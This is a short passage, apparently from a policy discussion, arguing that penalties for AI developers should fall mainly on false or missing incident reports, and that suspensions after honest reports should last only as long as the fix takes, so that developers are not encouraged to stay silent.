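These costs are lower if the heaviest penalties apply only to false or missing reports, because a developer can avoid those penalties by reporting what it knows. A suspension after an honest report should last only as long as the developer needs to fix the problem. Otherwise, the developer would do better to stay silent.
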